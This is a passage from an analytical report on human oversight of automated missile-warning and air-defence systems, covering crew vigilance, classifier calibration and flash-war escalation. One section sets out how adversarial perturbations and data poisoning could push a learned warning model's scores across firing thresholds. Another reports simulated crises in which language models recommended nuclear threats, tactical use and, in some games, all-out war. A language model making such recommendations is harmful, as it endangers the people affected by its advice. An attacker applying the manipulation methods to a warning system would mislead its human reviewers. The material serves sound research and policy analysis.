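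Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, also declines. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to produce it after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do so reliably. People who supervise an automated system have little to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch. They notice problems later than people operating the system themselves, and take longer to understand them. Over months, they also lose the skills needed to take over.

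The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg had both been fighting that day, so boredom cannot explain their mistakes. They had good reason to expect an attack, and they read doubtful tracks as hostile. Too much activity in the past hour can therefore make a crew check badly, as can months in which nothing happens.

### Hawley's warm body

Hawley concluded from 35 years with Patriot that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in effect, a fully automated system. American policy had long required "positive human control" over such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials considered "a warm body" at the control station enough to meet the requirement. An operator who approves every label the computer produces adds delay without preventing any errors.

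Hawley describes the Army's training of Patriot crews before 2003 as too short and too dependent on rote drills, which taught crews to complete a procedure without examining the target. He calls the resulting skills "brittle", the word engineers use for software that fails in situations its designers did not foresee. A crew trained this way is likely to fail on the same unusual events as the computer, which are the events the crew is there to catch.

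He had warned the Army about this in a 1992 paper. After the shoot-downs, a member of the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. The Army then began teaching operators to question the system's labels and added incidents like those of 2003 to their training. But it did not make the courses much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Operators still made mistakes in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

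Hawley's argument is sound for crews who defer to the computer, but an untrained crew can also do worse than the machine. The crew of the Vincennes added an error that was not in the ship's data. Hawley also warns that operators who distrust the automation and supervise it too closely may be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack. He says he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon. This makes his rule harder to apply, since a commander cannot easily tell which crews it describes.

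Annett and Giordano, who proposed mandatory checkpoints, argue that passive monitoring is not enough. They also want operators to be able to question an output and find out how the system produced it. These are reasonable aims, but their essay is an opinion piece with no test of whether such reviews catch more errors.

### What West Point cadets did with bad advice

Kahn and colleagues provide some of the little experimental evidence from people in military training. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took part in an online experiment for a small amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

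Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice attempts with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and this source was described as either extensively tested or still in testing.

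The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of those rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
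| Did not switch to a correct AI answer, as a share of those rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice from the AI. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was not, and whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference to them. The young members of the public barely responded to either description. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. But the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one, so the result shows only that cadets listened to claims about testing, which would help a real crew if the claims were true.

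The finding on algorithm aversion is weaker than it looks. Kahn and colleagues counted participants as averse if they did not switch to a correct answer, but they acknowledge that confidence in one's first answer could have the same effect. The results also seem to include rounds in which cadets had no reason to switch. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the results include 516. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of them. The 44% therefore probably includes many cadets who were right from the start and received advice that agreed with them.

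The reason the cadets did better is also uncertain. They may have been better at recognising aircraft. The public scored 52% in practice, about what guessing between two answers would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and found that the gap remained, but they could not adjust for every difference between American cadets in 2025 and young people in nine countries in 2022. They also did not assign anyone to receive training or go without it.

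The experiment also tested only errors of commission. Nobody had to notice a danger the AI had missed, watch a screen for hours, or contradict a commanding officer. The 8.3% is therefore more useful as evidence that people can reject a machine's mistake when they can check it than as an estimate of how often a crew would fire wrongly.

### When people did catch the error

People have rejected false alarms in real systems too. Petrov rejected one at the Soviet satellite control station in 1983, and a Patriot crew rejected another on the night a different battery shot down Lieutenant White. The surviving records are uneven, and nobody knows how many errors crews caught without reporting them, so these cases are not a fair sample. Comparing them with the failures still gives some idea of what helps people reject false alarms.

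In the clearest successes, reviewers had independent evidence that could contradict the label. In June 1980 it came from the sensors' own readings, and for the Patriot crew it came from the target's flight data. The Gettysburg had IFF and Link 16 for this purpose, but both were unreliable, and the operators on duty did not know about the IFF fault. Reviewers therefore need to know whether their instruments are working as well as what they show.

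More time helped the Patriot crew, who were further from the front, and a few more minutes might have allowed the operator near Tehran to reach his command centre. But the Gettysburg's crew and the rest of its strike group had enough time, according to the investigators, and did not use it. The proposed minimum review times would do little for a crew in that position unless someone was also assigned to look for evidence against the label.

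Experience of false alarms probably also helps. American officers dismissed the false missile counts of 6 June 1980 much faster than those of 3 June, probably in part because they had just learned what the fault looked like. Hawley recommends giving trainees difficult cases from which they can learn when to trust the system. If every alarm in a drill is real, they learn to trust it every time. But too much training on false alarms could lead reviewers to dismiss real attacks, and dismissing even one in eight would make the review in the earlier example worthless.

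Reviewers also need to be free to reject an alarm. Petrov could report that an alarm was false, and the rules in 2003 allowed Patriot crews to fire in self-defence but did not require it. Formal permission may not be enough for a junior sailor who has to contradict a captain during an attack. Hawley points to organisations where people stay wary and catch small errors before they grow, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Even these organisations can lose that habit. Within five months of the Gettysburg's mistake, the carrier Truman lost one jet that rolled out of the hangar and another when a cable failed on landing. According to Breaking Defense, investigators found that communication was poor in the first case and that sailors had missed visible faults during inspections in the second.

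## What changes when a learned model does the classifying

The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss could criticise the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile because programmers had written them down. A learned model contains no such list. Engineers give it thousands of labelled examples, such as missile plumes and sunlit clouds, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The model then gives each new event a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a label.

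Most existing warning software follows hand-written rules. A rule might label an object a missile if it is fast enough, follows a ballistic path and does not answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. Militaries have used such if-then rules in nuclear operations for decades (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019). The rules work well in predictable settings but often badly in situations their designers did not foresee. Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers of calculation, can pick up patterns that nobody could write out as a rule.

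*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) notes that planners of nuclear systems have preferred software whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. It associates these qualities with deterministic systems, in which the same input always gives the same output. But a trained network can also be deterministic once engineers stop adjusting it. The more important difference is that nobody can read the network and work out which events will cross the threshold. Someone reading Patriot's rules before the war could have noticed that an aircraft with a broken IFF set might meet them if it descended towards a battery. With a network, testers have to think of that case and try it.

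### When a score of 90% means 90%

The thresholds worked out earlier apply to the probability that an event is an attack. A model's score can be used as that probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the events it scores at 90% are attacks, and likewise for every other score.

In the earlier battery example, the crew fire at once if the probability is above 75% and review anything between about 6% and 75%. Suppose a model scores 1,000 events at 90%, but only 600 of them are real. The true probability is therefore 60%, so all 1,000 belong in review. The battery fires on every one, including 400 harmless objects, and nobody can undo a hit. Firing has an expected loss of 0.4 per event, compared with 0.25 for a review that always finds the right answer in time.

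A model can rank every attack above every harmless event and still be miscalibrated, with scores that are all too high. If 1 event in 1,000 is an attack, a model that scores every event at 0.1% is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it can't distinguish attacks from harmless events. When the ranking is good, engineers can correct the scores by replacing each one with the share of past events at that score that were attacks. This requires known outcomes for those events and enough real attacks among them.

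Training can also give a model the wrong starting estimate of how common attacks are. When only 1 example in 1,000 is an attack, a model can be 99.9% accurate by calling everything harmless, so engineers often train on a more even mix. If half the training examples were attacks, a well-calibrated score of 99% means the evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by 99. Where only 1 event in 1,000 is an attack, the same evidence gives a probability of 9%, as one alarm did in the earlier sensor example. Engineers can correct the score if they know how common attacks really are, but nobody knows this for nuclear attacks.

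### Too few attacks to check against

Checking calibration is slow even with plenty of data. If 90 of 100 events scored at 90% turn out to be real, the true share could still plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. Nobody can begin this check for nuclear attack, the most important label, because no warning system has ever detected one.

Harmless events are common enough to test a classifier on, but even thousands of them can't rule out occasional false alarms. American command posts held about 3,850 missile display conferences in the 18 months to June 1980. If a classifier had correctly dismissed that many harmless events in a row, testers could say with 95% confidence only that its false-alarm rate was below about 1 in 1,300. At the same volume of events, that could mean up to about two false alarms a year.

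Missile launches are much more common than nuclear attacks. Test flights, space launches and the recent war with Iran have produced real plumes and radar tracks, so engineers can check whether objects labelled "missile" were missiles. They cannot check the label "attack" this way, because a real missile may be part of an exercise, as in March 1980. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) similarly argues that AI may detect launches well but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat. Engineers can add simulated attacks to the training data, but the model then learns the simulation's assumptions about how an enemy would attack.

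A model that is calibrated in peacetime may not stay calibrated in war. Jamming, debris, burning fuel depots, damaged sensors and unfamiliar missiles could all produce readings unlike those in the training data. The model still scores these events, and it may give one a 2% or 98% score, outside the middle band that goes to human review, even though unfamiliar events most need a person's attention. Hand-written software has the same weakness. In 1983, the software for Soviet satellites mishandled reflected sunlight. Engineers can add a separate check that sends unfamiliar readings to review, but someone then has to decide how unfamiliar a reading must be to trigger it.

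### Pushing an event across the line

An enemy can also create unfamiliar readings on purpose. Suppose a model adds up evidence from 100 measurements of an approaching missile, such as the brightness of its plume at successive moments. The total is the logarithm of the odds, as in the earlier account of sequential testing. An attacker could alter each measurement too slightly for any one to look odd, but enough to lower the total by 0.04 each time, or by 4 over all 100. An event at +2.3, a probability of 91%, would then fall to −1.7, or about 15%, which is below the 20% threshold for firing.

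Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a model misclassify them. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that such inputs could fool most neural networks in use into confident mistakes, and that training on deceptive examples reduced the problem without solving it. They also described data poisoning, in which an adversary tampers with the examples a model learns from. For instance, a state might fly one kind of test so often that its rival's model learns to treat that flight path as harmless.

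The attacker can send a missile to review by lowering its score from 91% to 70%, without making it look harmless. In the earlier example, review takes 30 of the crew's 35 seconds and probably leaves them no time for a second shot. Someone could also make a harmless object look like an attack.

Deceiving a warning system is harder than deceiving a program that sorts photographs, because the attacker probably has no copy of the model to experiment on and has to shape a real plume or radar echo instead of editing a file. An attacker can also fool hand-written rules, for example by flying below a minimum altitude, but the rule's owner can see that gap and cover it with another sensor.

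### Use, testing and proposals in 2026

Public sources contain little evidence that any country uses a learned model to decide whether a missile launch is an attack. According to Mishra and Reiner, missile-warning systems use rule-based software to identify a launch and its path, and people then validate the result. The best-documented American use of newer methods close to nuclear warning is Pathfinder, which merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture for NORAD. Mishra and Reiner report that it has helped operators assess threats faster, but they describe it as a way of seeing the whole picture, which is a more limited task than deciding whether a launch is an attack.

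The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) reports that China has built AI for decision-making and situational awareness into radars and early-warning platforms. This claim goes further than the technical papers Richter and Tom examined, but it doesn't establish whether the software classifies launches or only helps operators follow them.

In 2024, according to Agahi, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) mention progress on using AI to protect nuclear command systems against cyberattack, but say that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

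Much of the rest is still being planned or discussed. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon technology office, announced plans in September 2026 for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts miss. US Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it would use machine learning to speed up human decisions, and in the same statement asked for data scientists to do the work. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* describes a 2025 panel where Air Force and Space Force officers discussed what AI could do for nuclear command.

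The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues from contracts, government documents and commanders' statements that AI is entering the systems used to predict a nuclear launch, so that the United States could stop a missile before it leaves the ground. Such a prediction would have to rest on weaker evidence than a launch warning does, because there is no missile plume to detect. Contracts are good evidence of what the military wants to buy, but they don't reliably show whether a system works or what it does once operators have it.

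### Time saved and time spent checking

Better filtering of false alarms is the most convincing reason to use AI in warning. In the earlier sensor example, one alarm meant a 9% chance of attack. A model that removed nine in ten of the false alarms without removing any real ones would raise that chance to 50%. Agahi suggests that software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or recognise readings that point to a broken sensor. Faulty equipment has caused serious alarms, but the software that NORAD installed to catch the error of 3 June 1980 did not stop the same error three days later.

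The other hope is that AI could give decision-makers more time by quickly processing large volumes of satellite and radar data, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* argues. The time saved directly may be small, because computers in Marsh's timeline took only half a minute to label a launch as a threat, and faster software cannot make a missile enter a radar's view any sooner.

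Resolving false alarms faster could also provide more time. In the formula used by Barrett and colleagues, cutting the average time to resolve an alarm from 3.5 minutes to 1 minute reduces the chance that an apparent submarine attack is still unresolved at the deadline from 40% to 4%. That chance would rise if the new software made alarms harder to resolve.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, think that checking a learned model's alarms could use up all the minutes the software saves, or more. A high accuracy score describes the model's average performance and cannot show whether a particular alarm is one of its rare mistakes. Since one such mistake could lead to nuclear war, people would have to check every alarm. They could not rely on a sense of which mistakes are likely, because these models sometimes make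 errors that no person would make. Extracting the model's reasons, if that were possible at all, would take still more time.

This argument gives no timings, and it may overstate how much time checking adds. Officers already check the alarms that rule-based software produces, so only the extra checking counts against AI. They also do not always need an explanation for an alarm. In June 1980 nobody had to know why a display showed 2,020 missiles, because the sensors' own readings showed none. Officers could check an opaque model's output in the same way, as long as the sensor readings stayed separate from the model.

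A system that merges everything into one picture removes that test. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned that combining sources with AI "may create false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. A commander who wants the time savings would therefore be wise to keep at least one sensor out of the merged picture and give it its own display.

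### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Two studies from 2026 put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the role of a national leader or adviser. All the nuclear strikes in the studies were simulated.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions were described in words and ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

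| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| At least tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| At least a threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's two all-out wars both resulted from simulated accidents, though in each case it had already chosen an extreme step. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

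Twelve games had a deadline and nine did not. GPT-5.2's median peak on Payne's scale, where 450 is tactical nuclear use and 1,000 is all-out war, rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both groups.

Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the different stories in each scenario, but he thinks the pattern is consistent enough to attribute to the deadlines. These deadlines differed from the one a warning officer faces. They limited the number of turns, and there is no indication that they gave the models less time to think about each one. They also meant that a losing side had little to fear from retaliation after the last turn. That design could plausibly have produced a preference for desperate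 final moves, so the preference is weak evidence about judgement under a three-minute limit.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single recommendations instead of staged games. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which real country made the decision and ran every version five times on each of eight models, collecting about 380,000 responses. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

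The share of responses that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its responses, and Claude never did. The average share was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. Jensen and colleagues did not test the effect of deadlines.

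For anyone buying such a system, the most useful result may be how often the answers changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, with very different results. Part of the gap arises because Payne's study counted whole games and the other counted single answers. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would produce it in about 28% of games, compared with 64% for GPT-5.2. The rest may come from the setting, because Payne's models played a contest with a winner against an opponent that was usually escalating too.

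Neither study is good evidence about a classifier inside a warning system. Such a classifier takes in heat readings or radar tracks and returns a label that is either right or wrong. The language models read a written crisis and recommended a policy, and Jensen and colleagues deliberately set no correct answers. A model that recommends reckless policies could still be excellent at distinguishing a plume from a sunlit cloud. The method also caused some of the inconsistency. The researchers shuffled the options on every run and used a setting that adds randomness to a language model's choice of words, whereas engineers can set up a classifier to give the same reading the same score every time.

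The studies also left out most of what comes between a model's classification and a launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that studies like Payne's test a hypothetical situation, because governments are unlikely to let a machine make the launch decision. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* expresses doubt that any current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

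The results matter more for software that summarises intelligence or drafts options for a leader. Jensen and colleagues warn that language models could shape nuclear decisions through such software even if people make every choice, though they add that multiple-choice questions do not approximate real use. A model that recommends a nuclear threat on one run and restraint on the next would be a poor adviser, and a leader who asked only once would not see the inconsistency.

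## When two automated systems respond to each other

When bombers take off on a false alarm, the other side's radars and satellites detect real bombers in the air. If the number of bombers exceeds that side's threshold for raising its alert, it may scatter its own aircraft or send submarines to sea, and the first side's sensors will detect those moves. As with a test missile, a second kind of sensor would not correct the mistake, because it would only confirm that the bombers are in the air, and the mistake is about why they took off.

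### Bereanu's chain

Bereanu's *Self-Activation of the World Nuclear Weapons System* (1983) treated the two superpowers' arsenals as a single system that could activate itself. In the chain that Marsh criticised, a false alarm in the American warning system triggers an American launch, which triggers the Soviet warning system and then a Soviet launch.

Bereanu expected the false alarms to come from software, which he thought nobody could make free of errors. He calculated that faster missiles, or missiles based closer to their targets, could drastically raise the probability of self-activation. He also derived conditions under which that probability is 1, meaning that the war eventually happens.

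If the yearly risk of accidental war stays constant, however small it is, such a war becomes almost certain given enough time. At 0.9% a year, the median estimate by Barrett and colleagues, the chance of at least one accidental war passes 50% after 77 years. If the risk started at 0.9% and halved every year, the total chance would never reach 2%. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the risk falls over time, and Bereanu believed that the arms race was raising it.

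In support of her objection about the people in the chain, Marsh pointed out that separate computers controlled American warning and American launch, and that only trained staff could act on what the warning system showed. This means a warning could not trigger a launch automatically, but the argument is weaker for lesser responses. By her own account, the head of Strategic Air Command could send up the bombers to protect them once NORAD's commander had determined that an attack was coming. In June 1980 an airborne command post took off from Hawaii because of the type of conference someone had called. The other side may see such aircraft take off before anyone recalls them.

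*Breakthrough*, a collection of American and Soviet essays from the late 1980s, summarises the Soviet scientist Boris Raushenbakh's claim that two warning systems could both work perfectly and still be unstable together. His argument concerns readiness rather than launches. Because of secrecy, neither side knows exactly what the other is doing, so each has to respond to any possible danger signal by raising its readiness. The other side detects the change and raises its own. Better chips and extra sensors would not prevent this, since nothing has malfunctioned.

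The doubtful part of Raushenbakh's argument is that each side *has to* respond. How strongly it responds determines whether the alarm grows.

### When an alarm grows and when it fades

Suppose we could measure each side's alert as a single number above its peacetime level. A false alarm raises the first side's alert to 1. The second side responds by setting its own alert at g₂ times that level, and the first side then resets its alert at g₁ times the second side's. After n such exchanges, the first side's alert is

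(g₁ × g₂)ⁿ

If the product of the two factors is below 1, the alarm dies out. If it is above 1, the alarm grows.

| Response factors | Product | First side's alert after ten exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 and 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 1.2 and 1.2 | 1.44 | 38 |

If two sides each overreact by only 10%, the alert level is multiplied by 1.21 in each exchange and by 6.7 over ten exchanges. One restrained side can be enough to stop this growth. In the second row, one side overreacts by 50%, but the alert level still falls because the other side responds at 0.6 times the level it detects.

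If reviewers need ten minutes to recognise the original alarm as false, and each exchange takes one minute, ten exchanges happen before anyone intervenes. Suppose the first side has orders to scramble its bombers when its alert reaches 5. With both factors at 1.1, it crosses that threshold in the ninth exchange, a minute before the review ends. If each exchange took five minutes, only two would happen during the review, and the alert would reach about 1.5. Faster responses let an alarm grow further before people can stop it, though they do not affect whether it grows.

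The model assumes that each side follows the other down as readily as up. In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, Bracken compares the alerts of 1914 to ratchets, which turn only one way. The results are worse if nobody stands down and each new rise adds to the earlier ones. With both factors at 0.9, the first side's alert climbs to about 5.3 and stays there, even though the original alarm was false and each response was smaller than the one before. With both at 1.1, it reaches 34 after ten exchanges.

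The model also leaves out:

- **Limits on forces.** With one exchange a second, the formula multiplies the alert by a number 50 digits long in ten minutes. A real air force runs out of bombers to launch.
- **Limits on detection.** If a rise is too small for the other side to notice, the chain stops.
- **Reasons.** Leaders can ask what the other side is doing, explain their own moves or decide to ignore a provocation.
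- **Changing factors.** The model keeps g₁ and g₂ fixed, whatever the level of alert.

Bracken gives a reason to think the factors rise in a crisis. In calm times, a commander who sees one threatening move can also see that the rest of the other side's forces are quiet, so a small precaution is enough. On high alert, reports flood the headquarters, more prearranged responses come into force, and the usual checks are partly or wholly removed. The product could therefore be below 1 in peacetime and above 1 in a crisis. If so, the many false alarms that died out in peacetime are poor evidence of what would happen in one.

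Nobody has measured these factors for any pair of countries. In *Breakthrough*, the computer scientist Alan Borning points out that engineers cannot test the computers that control nuclear forces under the conditions of actual use. A loop that runs through two countries' secret systems is even harder to test, because neither country has access to the other's system.

### Three crises without automation

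Bracken's main example of mutual alerting is the outbreak of the First World War. In the decade before 1914, European general staffs had prepared interlocking mobilisation plans. Once one army began to mobilise, others did too, and political leaders lost control of the process. Nothing malfunctioned in the usual sense, which makes the case resemble Raushenbakh's. But people gave the orders, and historians still argue over how far the plans forced governments into war and how far governments chose it.

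A second case, from November 1956, shows how unrelated events can look like one attack. The Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising were under way when four reports reached American commanders in a single night:

| Report | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Unidentified jets over Turkey, and the Turkish air force on alert | Radar had picked up a flock of swans |
| A hundred Soviet fighters over Syria | A much smaller escort was bringing Syria's president home from Moscow |
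| A British bomber shot down over Syria | The bomber had a mechanical fault |
| A Soviet fleet passing through the Dardanelles | The fleet was on a long-scheduled exercise |

According to Bracken, General Andrew Goodpaster, a White House aide, reportedly feared that the reports might trigger NATO's operations plan, which then called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The Turkish alert was a real response to a false track and could have looked threatening to Moscow. But Bracken describes no Soviet counter-alert, so this was a near miss for one side's command system and only potentially a case of two sides escalating in response to each other.

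In Bracken's account, the nearest modern example of mutual alerting is from April 1978, when two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. From there they could have struck bomber bases and Washington with very little warning. The US Navy tracked them with underwater microphones. American commanders raised the alert at several bomber bases and later dispersed aircraft to other airfields, partly to show the Soviet Union that they knew about the submarines. Soviet satellites or other sensors apparently detected these measures almost at once, and the submarines soon returned to their usual positions.

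In the model, the Soviet response factor was negative, because the Soviets stepped back in response to a higher American alert. This is one case, and the submarines may have been due to leave anyway. But it does show that the same visible, reversible move can calm a confrontation if the other side understands it as a signal. Bracken warns that in a crisis, dispersing the bombers might have looked like preparation to attack.

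There is no publicly known case in which two automated warning systems drove each other to a higher alert without people choosing the steps. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 set off no known Soviet alert, though Brezhnev sent a letter complaining about the first. This is mildly reassuring, but the alarms were short and came in peacetime. Bracken argues that if the 1980 alarm had lasted a little longer, nearly a hundred B-52s would have flown to positions over the Arctic, where Soviet sensors would have been much more likely to notice them than when they were on the ground with their engines running. Most Soviet records of how officers handled such moments are also closed.

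### The flash-war argument and the crash of 2010

Some writers expect AI to make a "flash war" more likely. In a flash war, automated systems on both sides respond to each other so quickly that an incident becomes a war before people can intervene.

*Preventing a flash war*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, argues that escalation may be the best immediate move for an AI system built to win a battle, even if both sides end up worse off when both escalate. The paper adds that requiring human approval may only delay the process, because a commander with minutes to decide is likely to accept the system's recommendation.

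*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which this kind of escalation could begin. Governments program red lines into fleets of drones and tighten them during negotiations to look tough. The automated counterattacks are out of proportion to the violations that trigger them, so each one crosses a deeper red line on the other side. Leaders who want to reverse the process look weak at home. The scenario matches the model with both factors above 1 and adds a political reason why the escalation is hard to reverse. The paper presents it as a possibility to avoid, and because it is invented, it cannot show how likely such an escalation is.

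The main real-world evidence comes from the stock market. *Preventing a flash war* relies on the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which automated retaliation causes something similar with missiles. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of the report by the two American market regulators that investigated the crash.

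Share prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program set to target sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They then began selling, and were soon trading the same contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts,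 using some manual trading and programs that did consider price and time.

The program and the other traders therefore formed a loop like the one in the model. Since the program sold 9% of the volume, the loop could keep growing by itself only if each contract the program sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading. The summary does not report how much trading each contract led to, but it shows that longer-term investors sold more than 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45. The program accounted for about 35,000 of these, and other investors sold the rest.

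Between 2:41 and 2:45 the price of the E-mini fell by more than 5%. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade could go through. Selling pressure eased somewhat and buyers came back. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the E-mini then rose by more than 40 points in three minutes. The pause stopped the fall even though the fund's program, which had helped to start it, kept selling until about 2:51 as prices rose.

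Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. Together, they and the slower middlemen never held more than 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 on sale. Their computers had not malfunctioned, but the large sale overwhelmed them. This is the best support the crash gives to the flash-war argument, because it matches Raushenbakh's claim that systems without faults can be unstable together. It fits less well with *Preventing a flash war*, which describes the high-frequency algorithms as the primary drivers of the crash.

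A pause that applied to everyone stopped the fall in the futures market, but separate pauses by individual firms, though each was prudent, helped to cause a second crisis in the market for individual shares. Many firms' systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Some firms then withdrew altogether. There were almost no buyers for the remaining sell orders, and some shares changed hands for a penny while others sold for $100,000.

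### Where the comparison fails

Trading programs can exchange thousands of contracts in seconds, but bombers take minutes to get into the air and a land-based missile flies for about half an hour. If each visible move and the response to it took 15 minutes, a ten-minute review would end before the first exchange was complete. Faster software would shorten only part of that time, because the aircraft would still fly at the same speed. Leaders also gain little by ordering nuclear retaliation earlier than the incoming weapons' flight time requires, and they lose the chance to discover a mistake.

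Finite stocks of weapons would limit an exchange between air-defence batteries or drones. A battery can fire each interceptor only once, whereas high-frequency traders could sell the same contracts to one another repeatedly. This limit would not protect either country in a nuclear exchange, because the arsenals could destroy both long before they ran out.

A flash war would be worse than the crash in one respect, because nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards as the exchanges cancelled trades. After the market closed, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades, which were all those made at prices 60% or more away from their level at 2:40.

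The market also had a reason to recover that a military confrontation may lack. No news about the companies justified such a sudden fall, and lower prices gave buyers a reason to return. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke. An international crisis is major news, and a pause might not calm either side if each receives more evidence of the other's hostility during it.

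Finally, the exchange could stop all the traders in its market at the same time, but no authority can stop two armed forces that way. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay acknowledges this and proposes a treaty that would build delays into the weapons themselves. Without such a treaty, a country that pauses has to trust its enemy to pause too.

### Moves that need no missile

Defenders of the flash-war argument can reply that missiles are the wrong test, because the argument is strongest where deciding takes longer than acting. In those cases, automation removes most of the delay. An order to raise an alert can be sent as quickly as any other message, even if moving the forces takes longer. Cyber operations can disrupt a network within seconds of a command, at least if the attacker already has a way in.

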